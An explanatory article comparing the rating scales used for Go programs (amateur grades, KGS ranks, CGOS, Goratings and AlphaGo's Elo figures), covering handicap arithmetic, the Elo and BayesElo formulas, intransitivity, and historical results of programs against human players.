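# Rating scales for computer Go: KGS ranks, CGOS, dan grades, Goratings and AlphaGo's Elo

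## How ranks and Elo ratings measure strength in Go

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Chinese writers were sorting Go players into nine classes by the second century, and Japan set up a formal ranking system in the seventeenth. Go programs came much later and played badly for decades. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap.

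Programmers and researchers have reported the strength of Go programs on at least five scales: the kyu and dan grades of amateur players; the ranks of KGS, an online server where people and some programs play; the Elo ratings of CGOS, a server for programs only; the ratings of professionals on the website Goratings; and the Elo figures in DeepMind's AlphaGo papers. Working out how fast programs improved, or how much stronger AlphaGo was than earlier programs, requires comparing ratings across these scales, which is difficult.

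### Komi and handicap stones

Black moves first, which is an advantage. To cancel it, White receives extra points, called komi, in the final score. Komi is commonly 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point prevents draws, but *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) lists komi on CGOS's small 9 by 9 board as 7.0 since 2016, which allows them. An even game has normal komi and no other adjustment.

To make games between unequal players closer, the weaker player traditionally takes Black and starts with two to nine extra stones on the board, and White gives up komi. Amateur grades are based on this handicap system, and one grade of difference should equal one handicap stone. Kyu grades count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and amateur dan grades then count up from 1. Professional dan grades are a separate series with much narrower steps.

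Traditional Go handicaps are worth half a move less than the gap in grades, whatever the size of the gap. When Black has K handicap stones on the board and White is to move, Black has had K − 1 extra turns, because in an even game White's first turn comes after one black stone. The missing komi is worth about half a turn more, since swapping who goes first shifts the game by a whole turn and komi splits the difference. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the first AlphaGo paper, uses the same count: K stones equal K − 1/2 free moves without komi, and K − 1 if White keeps it. A free move is one extra turn at the start, counted after allowing for komi. For a gap of one grade, White by custom only gives up komi, which is worth half a free move.

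### Stones against winning chances

One way to measure the gap in strength between two Go players is to find the number of handicap stones at which each wins half the games. Programmers have also used handicaps to compare programs. *The Computer Go Ladder*, an informal competition, recorded how many stones each program could give the program on the rung below, and a programmer who thought their program had improved could issue a challenge to change that number.

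Strength can also be measured by playing even games and counting how often the stronger player wins, but this measure may not agree with the one based on handicap stones. In January 2017 players argued about this in Vargo's forum thread, *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?*. One of them, a British 4-dan amateur, had won 31 of 32 games against an American 5-dan and still would not have felt confident giving that opponent two stones. The same player guessed that two stones would decide 95% or more of games between top professionals but perhaps 60% between 14-kyu players. These figures are guesses, but the trend is right, because strong players turn a small lead into a win more reliably. A stone therefore adds more to the chance of winning among strong players than among weak ones, and no single conversion between stones and win percentages holds at every level.

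One advantage of handicap stones is that they add up, so they can measure large gaps in strength. Another player in the thread once gave a near-beginner 41 stones, based on their difference in rank, and won by only 10 points. Win percentages can't measure a gap that large, because the stronger player would win virtually every even game whether the gap was 25 grades or 41.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the rating system that bears his name for chess. Every player has a number R, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

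P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one.

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Chance of winning an even game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 230 | 3.8 to 1 | 79.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

The Elo formula gives a player's expected score, which in chess counts a draw as half a win. A fractional komi prevents ties in Go, so the expected score is the player's chance of winning.

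The 230-point row is included because Silver and colleagues equate a gap of that size with a 79% chance of winning, and roughly with one amateur dan grade on KGS. However, the formula in their methods section uses the exponential function, with base e, where it should use base 10. With their stated constant of 1/400, that formula would give a player with a 230-point lead only a 64% chance of winning. Base 10 gives 79%, and the program they used to compute the ratings also uses base 10, so the printed formula looks like a mistake and AlphaGo's points are ordinary Elo points.

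### Anchors and pools

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. Pratesi calls such a scale "open-ended floating" in *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*. For example, East Germany's Go commission adopted Elo ratings in 1989 and put 20 kyu at 0, which placed 1 dan at 2000. From 1998, the European Go Federation put 20 kyu at 100 and therefore 1 dan at 2100, a shift that did not reflect any increase in strength.

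Game results alone cannot determine a rating scale's zero point, so someone has to choose it, usually by fixing the rating of one player, the anchor. On CGOS, one line typed into the server's database sets a copy of the old program GNU Go to 1800. Silver and colleagues anchored AlphaGo's scale to Fan Hui, using the 2,908 points that Goratings gave him when they submitted the paper. KGS uses a group of players. As KGS's *Anchors* explains, the server computes all ranks and then shifts them together until the group's average rank equals the average that the administrators assigned to it. Some games allow a less arbitrary choice. In Hex, a simpler board game, a program can play perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets perfect play to zero and counts downward. This method doesn't work for Go on a full-sized board because nobody knows what perfect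 play looks like there.

An anchor fixes the zero, but the other ratings still depend on the rating pool, the set of players whose games against one another determine them. Because real players do not fit Elo's model exactly, the pool affects the ratings themselves as well as their precision. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) anchors its scale to a baseline program at 1000 points, and reports that the ratings of unchanged programs could still change significantly when other programs entered or left the comparison. Ratings within one pool can also drift, meaning that a player of unchanged strength receives a different rating as the years pass and opponents come and go. On the computer Go mailing list, Coulom and Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, compared two entries of the program Crazy Stone from different years.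 Coulom, its programmer, thought the newer entry was if anything slightly stronger, but it was rated 3618 and the older one 4065, so the rating for a given strength had fallen by about 450 points in three years.

### Transitivity

Elo's model gives each player one number, which makes it easy to test. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at three to one, the model predicts that A will beat C at nine to one, or 90% of the time. Ratings need this strong form of transitivity, in which A's margin over C follows from the other two margins. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove that ratings can reproduce a table of winning chances only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every triangle of players.

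Go programs break the rule. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, looked at DeepMind's own results for several versions of AlphaGo and the commercial program Zen, and found a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors. It involves an AlphaGo version with the value network (a neural network that judges positions), a version with the policy network (one that proposes moves), and Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues then fitted Elo ratings to seven AlphaGo versions and Zen and compared the predictions with the results:

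| Pairing | Games won by the first-named | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The ratings pick the wrong winner in two pairings out of three. No other ratings would get all three right, because the programs beat each other in a cycle and ratings place them in a single order. Balduzzi and colleagues corrected the predictions by giving each program two more numbers that capture how it fares against particular opponents, but none of the five scales does this. The cycle appeared when Tuyls and colleagues included an unrelated program among versions of AlphaGo, which is a reason for caution about ratings based on games within one family of programs.

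Elo can misrank players even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player by any ordinary standard, but if all three play each other equally often, B wins more games in total. Elo ratings reproduce those totals, so B is rated highest. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes a family of such cases. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when the margins between players don't add up, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a developer can exploit this by entering many copies of an opponent their program beats, which raises the program's rating.

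Converting a rating from one scale to another assumes transitivity at every step. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that one version of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, would have a Goratings rating of 3813, 3419 or 3174, depending on the anchor. The world's top player was rated 3845 at the time, so the estimates place the program between 32 and 671 points behind the best human.

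### How BayesElo fits the ratings

Chess federations update ratings game by game, moving points from the loser to the winner. This method is simple but wastes information. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two newcomers who play many games against each other and none against anyone else. If one of them then plays established players and turns out to be strong, the other must be strong too, but a game-by-game system leaves the other's rating unchanged.

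BayesElo, which Rémi Coulom released in 2005, avoids this by estimating all the ratings at once from a list of results. For any proposed set of ratings, the Elo formula gives the probability of each result, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the ratings fit the whole list. BayesElo starts from a rough guess and adjusts the ratings in repeated rounds, improving the fit each time, until they settle. It also reports an uncertainty for each rating. The method treats each player's strength as constant, which suits a program that no longer changes better than a human. Whole-history rating, the method behind Goratings, extends it to players whose strength changes.

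The improvement over cruder methods can be large. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives an example with four chess players in which A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. An older program, Elostat, put B 218 points above C, although their only game against each other was a draw. BayesElo put C 16 points above B because C had drawn with the black pieces.

The rating program also needs a prior, an assumption about the ratings that it makes before processing any games. BayesElo's prior is that players' ratings are probably close together, so a large gap requires more evidence. In Coulom's example, a single win puts the winner 82 points ahead, and ten wins out of ten put the winner 338 points ahead. In his tests of whole-history rating, the prior was one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an imaginary player rated zero.

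Without a prior, a player who has never lost has no finite rating. Ten straight wins are likely with a lead of 1,000 points, more likely with a lead of 2,000, and more likely still with any larger lead. KGS's *Rating System Math* notes that the most probable rank of a player without losses is also infinite in the KGS formula, so the server instead shows a rank based on the player's strongest win, with a question mark beside it.

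### What a perfect record proves

This matters in computer Go because some of its most famous results are perfect records. AlphaGo won its formal match against Fan Hui 5–0, and around New Year 2017 a later version, playing online as Master, won 60 fast games against professionals.

A clean sweep does set a lower bound on the winner's Elo lead. If the true chance of winning one game is p, and the games are independent, the chance of winning n in a row is p^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/n). With any smaller p, a sweep would happen less than one time in twenty, so this is the 95% lower bound on the winning chance. The corresponding lead in Elo points is 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). The last column below instead shows the lead estimated with a mild prior, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the same opponent.

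| Record | Lower bound on winning chance | Lower bound on lead | Lead with one imaginary win and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 54.9% | 34 | 311 |
| 10–0 | 74.1% | 183 | 417 |
| 60–0 | 95.1% | 516 | 714 |
| 100–0 | 97.0% | 607 | 802 |

Five straight wins are compatible with a lead so small that the loser would win 45 of every 100 games. Even a 100–0 score is evidence of a lead of only about 600 Elo points or more. Neither score sets an upper limit on the lead, since a player who always wins would produce the same record.

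Published estimates for perfect records therefore depend heavily on what the estimator added. In the thread that Vargo opened, one poster took 49 Master wins against opponents with known ratings, added one imaginary loss "to give a lower boundary", and got a winning rate of 98% and a lead of 676 points. With half an imaginary loss, the same games give a lead of 796. Each further halving adds another 120 points, and nothing in the game results determines how large the imaginary loss should be. The only way to avoid this is to find opponents strong enough to win sometimes, or to give a handicap.

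### Three generations of programs

The programs on these scales fall into three generations. Until the mid-2000s, programmers wrote Go knowledge by hand, as patterns and rules, and combined it with local search. GNU Go, the usual example, won the 19 by 19 tournament at the 2003 Computer Olympiad with ten wins in ten games, and has since served mostly as a benchmark for other programs. The second generation began in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which judges a move by sampling many continuations and searches deeper where the samples are promising. *Rémi Coulom's Home Page* dates his paper on the method to May of that year. Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and Fuego belong to this generation. Neural-network programs followed in 2015 and 2016, starting with AlphaGo. They kept the tree search but used trained networks to propose moves and judge positions. Yamashita's graph of the best CGOS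 ratings shows slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump on the full-sized board in 2016. The server was closed for most of the time between.

Coulom turns up on nearly every side of this history. He wrote Crazy Stone, BayesElo and whole-history rating, and he hosts Goratings. The scales nevertheless remain separate, each with its own unit, zero point and pool:

| Scale | Unit | Zero point | Pool | Years in use |
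|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur kyu and dan grades | One grade, nominally one handicap stone | Custom of each country or club | Members of that country or club | Formal ranks in Japan since the 17th century |
| KGS ranks | One rank, nominally one handicap stone | Average of a group of anchor players | People and programs with rated games on KGS | Since 2000 |
| CGOS | Elo point | GNU Go at 1800 | Programs only | By 2006; closed from 2012 to 2015 |
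| Goratings | Elo point, by whole-history rating | A constant that the site chooses | Mainly professional players | Since 2015 at the latest |
| AlphaGo papers | Elo point, by BayesElo in 2016 | Fan Hui at 2,908 | AlphaGo versions, a few other programs, Fan Hui | 2016 and 2017 |

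## Amateur kyu and dan grades, and handicap matches against professionals

Each grade is worth one handicap stone, so a 3 dan should give a 1 dan two stones. There is no grade between 1 dan and 1 kyu, so a 3 dan is five grades above a 3 kyu and should give five stones.

A player called jlt copied European tournament results from the European Go Federation's database into a forum thread, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018). When dan players gave weaker opponents the customary handicap for their difference in grade, the weaker player won 1,843 of 4,586 games, or 40%. The share stays between 37% and 45% for every gap from one grade to nine, so each extra stone makes up for roughly one grade. The stronger player's steady edge is about what one would expect from a customary handicap that is half a stone too small.

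### Who counts as 1 dan

Handicaps fix only the differences between grades, and no organisation decides for the whole world who counts as 1 dan. In many places players choose their own kyu grade, while associations award dan grades for exams or tournament results. A 2 kyu in one country may therefore be a 5 kyu in another.

Even within Europe, every national association has its own policies on grades, according to *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (gennan, 2020). gennan is Dave de Vos, a Dutch member of the commission that revised the European ratings. Local customs also affect those ratings, because the system gives newcomers the rating of whatever grade they declare and resets the rating of anyone who moves up two grades at once. Some associations forbid such jumps even for beginners who improve quickly, while others are generous. A Romanian player in the same thread had reviewed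 the Romanian federation's special promotions and found that most of the promoted players were overrated.

OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021) projected that a 1 dan on OGS, an online server, would be 0.7 stones weaker than a European federation 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American federation 1 dan. The European 1 dan would therefore be 1.5 stones stronger than the American one.

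In April 2021 the European Go Federation switched to a new rating formula. Its *Rating System Commission* had noted that European grades seemed out of line with those in the United States and East Asia. One cause was rating drift, since improving newcomers take points from established players. Under the new formula, a 1 kyu with 1992 points moved to 2068 points and could enter tournaments as a 1 dan without having improved.

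### Two meanings of 9 dan

Professional grades are perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart, whereas amateur grades are one stone apart. The range from professional 1 dan to 9 dan therefore spans only two or three stones. The European Go Database provisionally equates professional 1 dan with amateur 7 dan and spaces professional grades 30 rating points apart, compared with 100 for amateur grades. This puts a professional 9 dan between 9 and 10 dan on the amateur scale.

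Some online servers also award 9 dan to amateurs. In June 2013 the program Zen won a three-stone game against Takuto Ooomote, a 9 dan on the Tygem server. This is a much weaker result than beating a professional 9 dan at three stones.

Professional 9 dan also covers a wide range of strength, because there is no higher grade. Elom0 (2022) writes in *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI* that the veteran Korean professional Seo Bong-soo rated himself two stones weaker than his country's best players. Another poster in that thread adds that Japan gave up its promotion tournament about 20 years earlier, and that professional grades have not been tied to handicaps since.

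### How many Elo points one grade is worth

Rating systems that report grades need a rule for turning a gap in grades into a chance of winning. Three of them disagree widely about the same players. The table converts their predictions into ordinary Elo points:

| System | 1 kyu beats 2 kyu | Elo gap | 1 dan beats 2 kyu | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Go Association | 83.2% | 278 | 97.3% | 623 |
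| European Go Federation, until 2021 | 71.3% | 158 | 86.0% | 315 |
| IGS, an online server | 71.9% | 163 | 84.2% | 291 |

An American grade is nominally worth almost twice as many Elo points as a European one. The American system uses a bell curve of the same width at every level. This curve gives upsets a lower probability than Elo's curve does, so a two-grade gap is worth more than twice as many Elo points as a one-grade gap. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* gives the American figure as about 270 points per stone and calls it clearly too much for weak players.

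The European system lets the value of a grade grow with strength. Until 2021 it gave the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

In the European rating system, the weaker player's expected score was 1/(e^(*D*/*a*) + 1), apart from a tiny correction against drift. Here *D* is the gap in European points, and *a* fell from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at professional level. Elo's formula has the same form, with *a* fixed at 173.7, so one European point was worth 0.87 Elo points at 20 kyu, 1.74 at 1 dan and 2.48 at professional level.

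These values of a rested on little data. A participant in the 2021 revision describes the original curve in *New EGF algorithm implemented* as "more like a guess". The replacement, as coded in docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, gives the stronger player odds of

((3300 − R_weaker) / (3300 − R_stronger))^7

The next table compares both formulas with the actual results of even games from 2003 to 2018, which jlt also posted. Each row is for a player facing an opponent one grade stronger.

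| Weaker player | Games won by the weaker player | Elo gap from those games | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kyu | 43.7% | 44 | 116 | 57 |
| 5 kyu | 43.3% | 47 | 139 | 74 |
| 2 kyu | 40.2% | 69 | 158 | 90 |
| 1 dan | 36.4% | 97 | 174 | 106 |
| 3 dan | 33.8% | 117 | 193 | 128 |
| 5 dan | 28.4% | 161 | 217 | 162 |
| 6 dan | 21.8% | 222 | 232 | 187 |

One grade was worth five times as many Elo points at 6 dan as at 10 kyu. The old formula correctly had the gap between grades growing with strength, but it overstated the gap almost everywhere, by a factor of three for 5 kyu players. The true gaps are probably somewhat larger than those calculated from the games, because the table uses the grades players declared, and wrong grades pull the results towards 50%.

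The gap grows because strong players are more consistent. Elom0 values one stone at 12 points. Suppose a player one grade stronger finishes 12 points ahead on average, and the margins follow a bell curve. A 10 kyu's results then imply a standard deviation of about 75 points, so the stronger player often loses. For a 6 dan against a 7 dan, the standard deviation is about 15 points. This model is rough because many games end by resignation and grading errors add to the scatter.

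### The common table of grades and Elo

A widely copied table matches grades to "Elo ratings", with 20 kyu at 100, 1 dan at 2100 and professional 9 dan at 2940. The numbers come from the European system, in which 100 points make one amateur grade by definition. Reading them as ordinary Elo points distorts the scale at both ends:

| Grade | Points in the table | Distance from 1 dan, read as Elo | Distance from 1 dan in true Elo, by the 2021 formula |
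|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | −2,000 | −1,193 |
| 11 kyu | 1000 | −1,100 | −791 |
| 6 kyu | 1500 | −600 | −493 |
| 1 dan | 2100 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 dan amateur, 1 dan professional | 2700 | +600 | +843 |
| 9 dan professional | 2940 | +840 | +1,464 |

A program that reaches 1 dan has covered most of the distance from beginner to top professional in the table's points, but less than half of it in true Elo. Taken at face value, the points also give a professional 9 dan an 80% chance against a professional 1 dan, while the 2021 formula gives 97%. The 97% figure is uncertain because the 30-point spacing is provisional and most of the games behind the formula are between amateurs.

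The European system and Goratings also have different zero points, so the difference between Fan Hui's 2,759 points in the first and 2,908 in the second is meaningless.

The new formula also stops working at 3300 points, or 13 dan. In a post that betterlife quotes, gennan assumes that this limit is roughly perfect play and that a world champion is three or four stones below it, though nobody has measured the distance to perfect play.

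### Programs before 2006

The Ing Foundation, a Taiwanese Go charity, ran a yearly tournament for programs from 1985 to 2000. The winner could then earn extra prizes by beating young trainee professionals, who were about as strong as a European amateur 6 dan, at successively smaller handicaps. According to Nick Wedd's list of public games between people and programs on computer-go.info, Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991, and HandTalk won the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. No program ever won the nine-stone prize.

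computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts such results into grades by counting a handicap of n stones as n − 1/2 grades at every level. It equates professional 1 dan with amateur 6⅓ dan and adds a third of a grade for each professional step, so professional 9 dan equals amateur 9 dan. By this method, HandTalk's two wins in three games with an 11-stone handicap suggest that it was 5 or 6 kyu in November 1997.

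Other games from the same period imply very different ranks. In July 1997 Janice Kim, a professional 1 dan, gave HandTalk 25 stones and won by "only a few points" (Müller 2003, *Computer Go Game Records*). By the same arithmetic, HandTalk was about 19 kyu. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu, beat it at 17 stones by July 1998, which suggests 21 kyu or worse. In August 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan and the compiler of those game records, gave 29 stones to The Many Faces of Go, the program that played for the Ing prize three months later. He won, which would make the program weaker than 24 kyu.

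Much of the disagreement arises because handicap results from this period depend heavily on how well the person knew the program. Wedd writes that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve their results by nine stones or more. Gailly had spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses, and used the commercial version, which may also have been weaker than the one in the tournament.

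### The matches of 2008 to 2015

Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were harder to exploit because their moves are partly random, so a trap that worked once may not work again. Handicaps against professionals soon fell from nine stones to four. The table gives the main games on the full-sized board from Wedd's list. A dash means the list doesn't include the hardware, "p" marks a professional grade, and MoGoTW is a version of MoGo.

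| Date | Program | Hardware | Professional | Stones | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | 800 four-core machines | Kim Myungwan 8p | 9 | Won |
| Sep 2008 | MoGo | 200 four-core machines | Kim Myungwan 8p | 7 | Lost two |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8-core PC | Aoba Kaori 4p | 7 | Won |
| Feb 2009 | MoGo | 640 cores | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 7 | Won one, lost three |
| Feb 2009 | Many Faces of Go | 32 cores | James Kerwin 1p | 7 | Won |
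| Aug 2009 | Zen | 8 cores | O Meien 9p | 7 | Lost |
| Jul 2010 | MoGoTW | 512 cores | Catalin Taranu 5p | 7 | Won |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | 26 cores | Hayashi Kozo 6p | 5 | Won |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | 22 cores | Takemiya Masaki 9p | 5, then 4 | Won both |
| Jun 2012 | Zen | – | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 4 | Won |
| Aug 2012 | Crazy Stone | – | Catalin Taranu 5p | 4 | Won one, lost one |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone and Zen | – | Ishida Yoshio 9p | 4 | One win, one loss |
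| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | – | Yoda Norimoto 9p | 4 | Won |
| Mar 2014 | Zen | – | Yoda Norimoto 9p | 4 | Lost |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | – | Cho Chikun 9p | 4 | Won |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | – | Cho Chikun 9p | 3 | Lost |
| 2015 | Zen | – | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 4 | Lost |
| Nov 2015 | DolBaram | – | Lian Xiao 7p | 4, 5, 6 | Lost, lost, won |

By Wedd's arithmetic, a program that breaks even with a professional 9 dan at a four-stone handicap is 5.5 dan, about ten grades above HandTalk's result in 1997. More computing power explains little of the improvement after 2008, since Zen beat Takemiya on 22 cores, while MoGo had lost at seven stones on 800 cores.

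### What one handicap game can show

A single win is weak evidence of a program's strength. By the method used earlier for perfect records, one win in one game puts the 95% lower bound on the winning chance at 5%, which is a deficit of 512 Elo points after allowing for the handicap. A grade is worth around 200 points at this level, so Zen's four-stone win against Takemiya is, on its own, compatible with Zen being only 3 dan. Pooling games narrows the range somewhat. Programs won five of the eight four-stone games against 9 dans in the table, which gives a 95% range of 24% to 91% for their winning chance, or about 4.5 to 7.5 dan. This calculation treats three programs over three years as one player and all 9 dans as equally strong.

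The professionals were not equally strong opponents. DolBaram beat a 9 dan at four stones in March 2015, then lost to Lian Xiao, a 7 dan, at four stones and again at five. Their motivation may have varied too. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* questions how seriously professionals took these exhibition games. Some professionals also learned during their matches. At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, in every match where both sides won a game, the human lost the first game and won the rest.

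Accidents can also decide a single game. In the first of its seven-stone losses to Kim, with only 15 minutes per side, MoGo chased uncapturable stones for more than 30 moves. Yoda's win against Zen was narrow. According to an eyewitness report on the blog *computer go adventures*, Zen was a few points ahead until it made mistakes in the endgame and lost by about 1.5 points.

Handicap games raise a further problem, because programs of this kind choose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning and ignore the margin. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* gives the example of a program that prefers a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half to an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. When such a program receives a large handicap, it rates almost every move as winning, so it barely distinguishes good moves from slack ones and may give away its lead until the game is close. When it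 gives the handicap, it rates almost every move as losing and may play pointless moves. But the preference for safety can also help a program playing Black, the side that receives the handicap, because it only needs to protect its lead.

One remedy is dynamic komi, where the program plays as if the komi were different so that the game looks close. In the thread with the European statistics, a poster called lightvector thinks that strong programs handle handicaps differently from people even with such tricks, and jlt calls programs "very bad at handicap go". Both are players' opinions, and neither cites an experiment. The same concern applies to games between programs, including the four-stone games that DeepMind later used to test AlphaGo.

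Two handicap games at a 2012 event gave conflicting estimates of the program Fuego's strength. Fuego's *Exhibition Games* lists a win with two handicap stones against an amateur 6 dan, which suggests that the program was at least 4.5 dan. A professional 9 dan beat it decisively despite giving it six stones, which suggests less than 3.5 dan. With only one game against each opponent, the difference could be chance.

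Games without a handicap avoid the handicap problem. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan with about 2,540 European points, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015 in even games. The programs won two of the eight games, which puts them 191 Elo points behind him, or roughly one grade, and makes them 4 or 5 dan on the European scale. That is about a grade lower than the estimate from the four-stone games, but eight games are too few to confirm a difference of that size.

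## KGS ranks: programs rated against human players online

A program could play dozens of games a day on KGS, compared with a handful a year in exhibition matches. According to yoyoma's count in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), Zen19D, one of several accounts that ran the program Zen, had finished 14 rated games at a new rank by 14 March 2012 and 58 by 16 March. The opponents were whoever was online, and the server automatically calculated a rank from the results.

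### From results to a rank

KGS assumes that in an even game

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (rank of B − rank of A)))

KGS measures ranks in stones, so 3 dan is one stone stronger than 2 dan, and the parameter k sets how much each rank adds to the chance of winning. In a handicap game, the server lowers White's rank by one for each stone, then adjusts for komi. Like BayesElo, the server calculates the ranks that make the actual results most probable by refining them in repeated rounds, but its rounds never end because new games keep arriving.

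If a newcomer has beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu, the most probable rank is 5 kyu, halfway between, but the true rank could easily be anywhere from 8 kyu to 2 kyu. KGS therefore adds a question mark to the rank, which usually goes away after two or three wins and as many losses in close games.

KGS gives less weight to older games and to games against players whose own rank is uncertain. According to KGS's *Rating System*, only ranked games from the last 180 days count, and they must be on the full-sized board with at most six handicap stones. One player calculated in *Oddities in KGS ranking system* (2011) that someone who plays at a steady pace gets about 40% of their rank from the last month and 80% from the last three. A program's rank therefore still reflects the results of its weaker versions for months after an upgrade, unless its programmer opens a new account.

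The developer of the rating system, who posts as wms, explained in the same thread how they had tuned it. They computed ranks without the last month of games, then checked how much probability those ranks assigned to the omitted results. They calculated a separate score for handicap games. They also tried a version in which each player improved at a steady rate, but it ran much more slowly and predicted no better, so KGS treats a player's strength as constant over the whole period. A player's rank can therefore change while they are away, because past opponents have risen or fallen.

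### What one rank is worth in Elo points

KGS's explanation of the formula says that k varies with the players' strength but gives no values. *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, citing the KGS rating formula, lists each rank as worth 148 Elo points from 30 kyu to 5 kyu and 226 points from 2 dan upwards. Elo's formula has the same form but a different constant, so one rank is worth 400k / ln 10, or 173.7k, Elo points. The two figures therefore correspond to k = 0.85 and k = 1.30.

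| Players | k | Elo points per rank | Chance of beating a player one rank weaker | Two ranks weaker | Three ranks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to 5 kyu | 0.85 | 148 | 70.1% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 2 dan and up | 1.30 | 226 | 78.6% | 93.1% | 98.0% |

DeepMind's figure of 230 points per KGS dan rank is probably the same value, worked out from a winning chance rounded to 79%.

Both values are well above those from European tournament games, which are 47 points at 5 kyu and 117 at 3 dan. Wrongly declared grades explain some of the difference, since KGS avoids them by computing ranks from results. A KGS rank and a European grade may also differ in size.

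The formula also gives every handicap stone the same value. A poster in the thread with wms gave the example of a 7 dan giving a 2 dan five stones and 6.5 points of komi. The formula treats that game as even, and a sixth stone raises Black's chance of winning to 79%. The poster doubted that a sixth stone could matter so much. KGS acknowledges that the relation is probably not linear beyond a few stones. This affects programs in particular, because many of their rated games were handicap games.

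### The ranks that programs reached

The table covers the best-documented accounts. "9 × 15 s" means no main time and nine periods of 15 seconds; a player loses a period only by taking more than 15 seconds over a move. A dash marks missing information.

| Date | Account | Rank | Time for each side | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Zen19 | 1 dan | – | – |
| Aug 2010 | Zen19 | 3 dan, held for at least 20 games | Fast | – |
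| Aug 2010 | Zen19N | Between 1 kyu and 1 dan | 30 min + 5 × 30 s | – |
| Jun 2011 | bonobot (Crazy Stone) | 5 dan for a few days, then 4 dan | 9 × 15 s | – |
| Jun 2011 | Zen19D | 5 dan, held | 9 × 15 s | Six PCs, 26 cores |
| Jan 2012 | Zen19S | 5 dan | 20 min + 5 × 30 s | – |
| Mar 2012 | Zen19D | 6 dan, 62% of 58 games won | 9 × 15 s | PC cluster |
| Jan 2016 | Zen19X | 7 dan | – | 24 cores |
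| Aug 2016 | Zen19K | 8 dan | About 15 s a move | Two processors, four graphics cards |
| Sep 2016 | Zen19K2 | 9 dan | About 15 s a move | Same as Zen19K |

*Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* names Zen (1 dan) and Fuego (2 kyu) as the two highest-rated programs at the time. Many Faces of Go was 1 dan in August 2010. The first AlphaGo paper lists Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan, Pachi at 2 dan and GNU Go at 5 kyu. An undated list of tournament entrants on KGS has the account pachi2 at 2 kyu, three ranks below the paper's figure for Pachi, so a program's rank means little without the date and the account.

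Some of these ranks are better supported than others. In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, yoyoma (2010) announced Zen's 3 dan and counted a rank as held only after at least 20 games. Crazy Stone's 5 dan lasted a few days, and in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma distinguished it from Zen19D's, which lasted.

Twenty games give only a rough estimate of a program's rank. If a program wins ten of twenty games at handicaps that match the ranks, the 95% range for its true rank is about 0.7 ranks either way. Zen19D won 62% of its 58 games, which puts it about 0.4 ranks above the level at which the server was matching it, with a range from roughly zero to 0.8. So 6 dan fairly described Zen19D's results against its KGS opponents at that speed.

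The claim of 7 dan in January 2016 had weaker support at first. A British 4 dan in yoyoma's thread noted that nearly all of Zen19X's games were handicap games against low dan players, with only one even game against a 7 dan. Two days later the program had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans, and the same player found the rank more believable. Another poster noted that one of the 8 dans, the European professional Pavol Lisy, had played Zen without komi, which gave the program a small advantage.

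Published histories sometimes mix ranks from different accounts. A table in the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen at 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Both figures are one rank below Zen19D's, and the 2012 figure matches the rank of the slower account, Zen19S.

### Fast games

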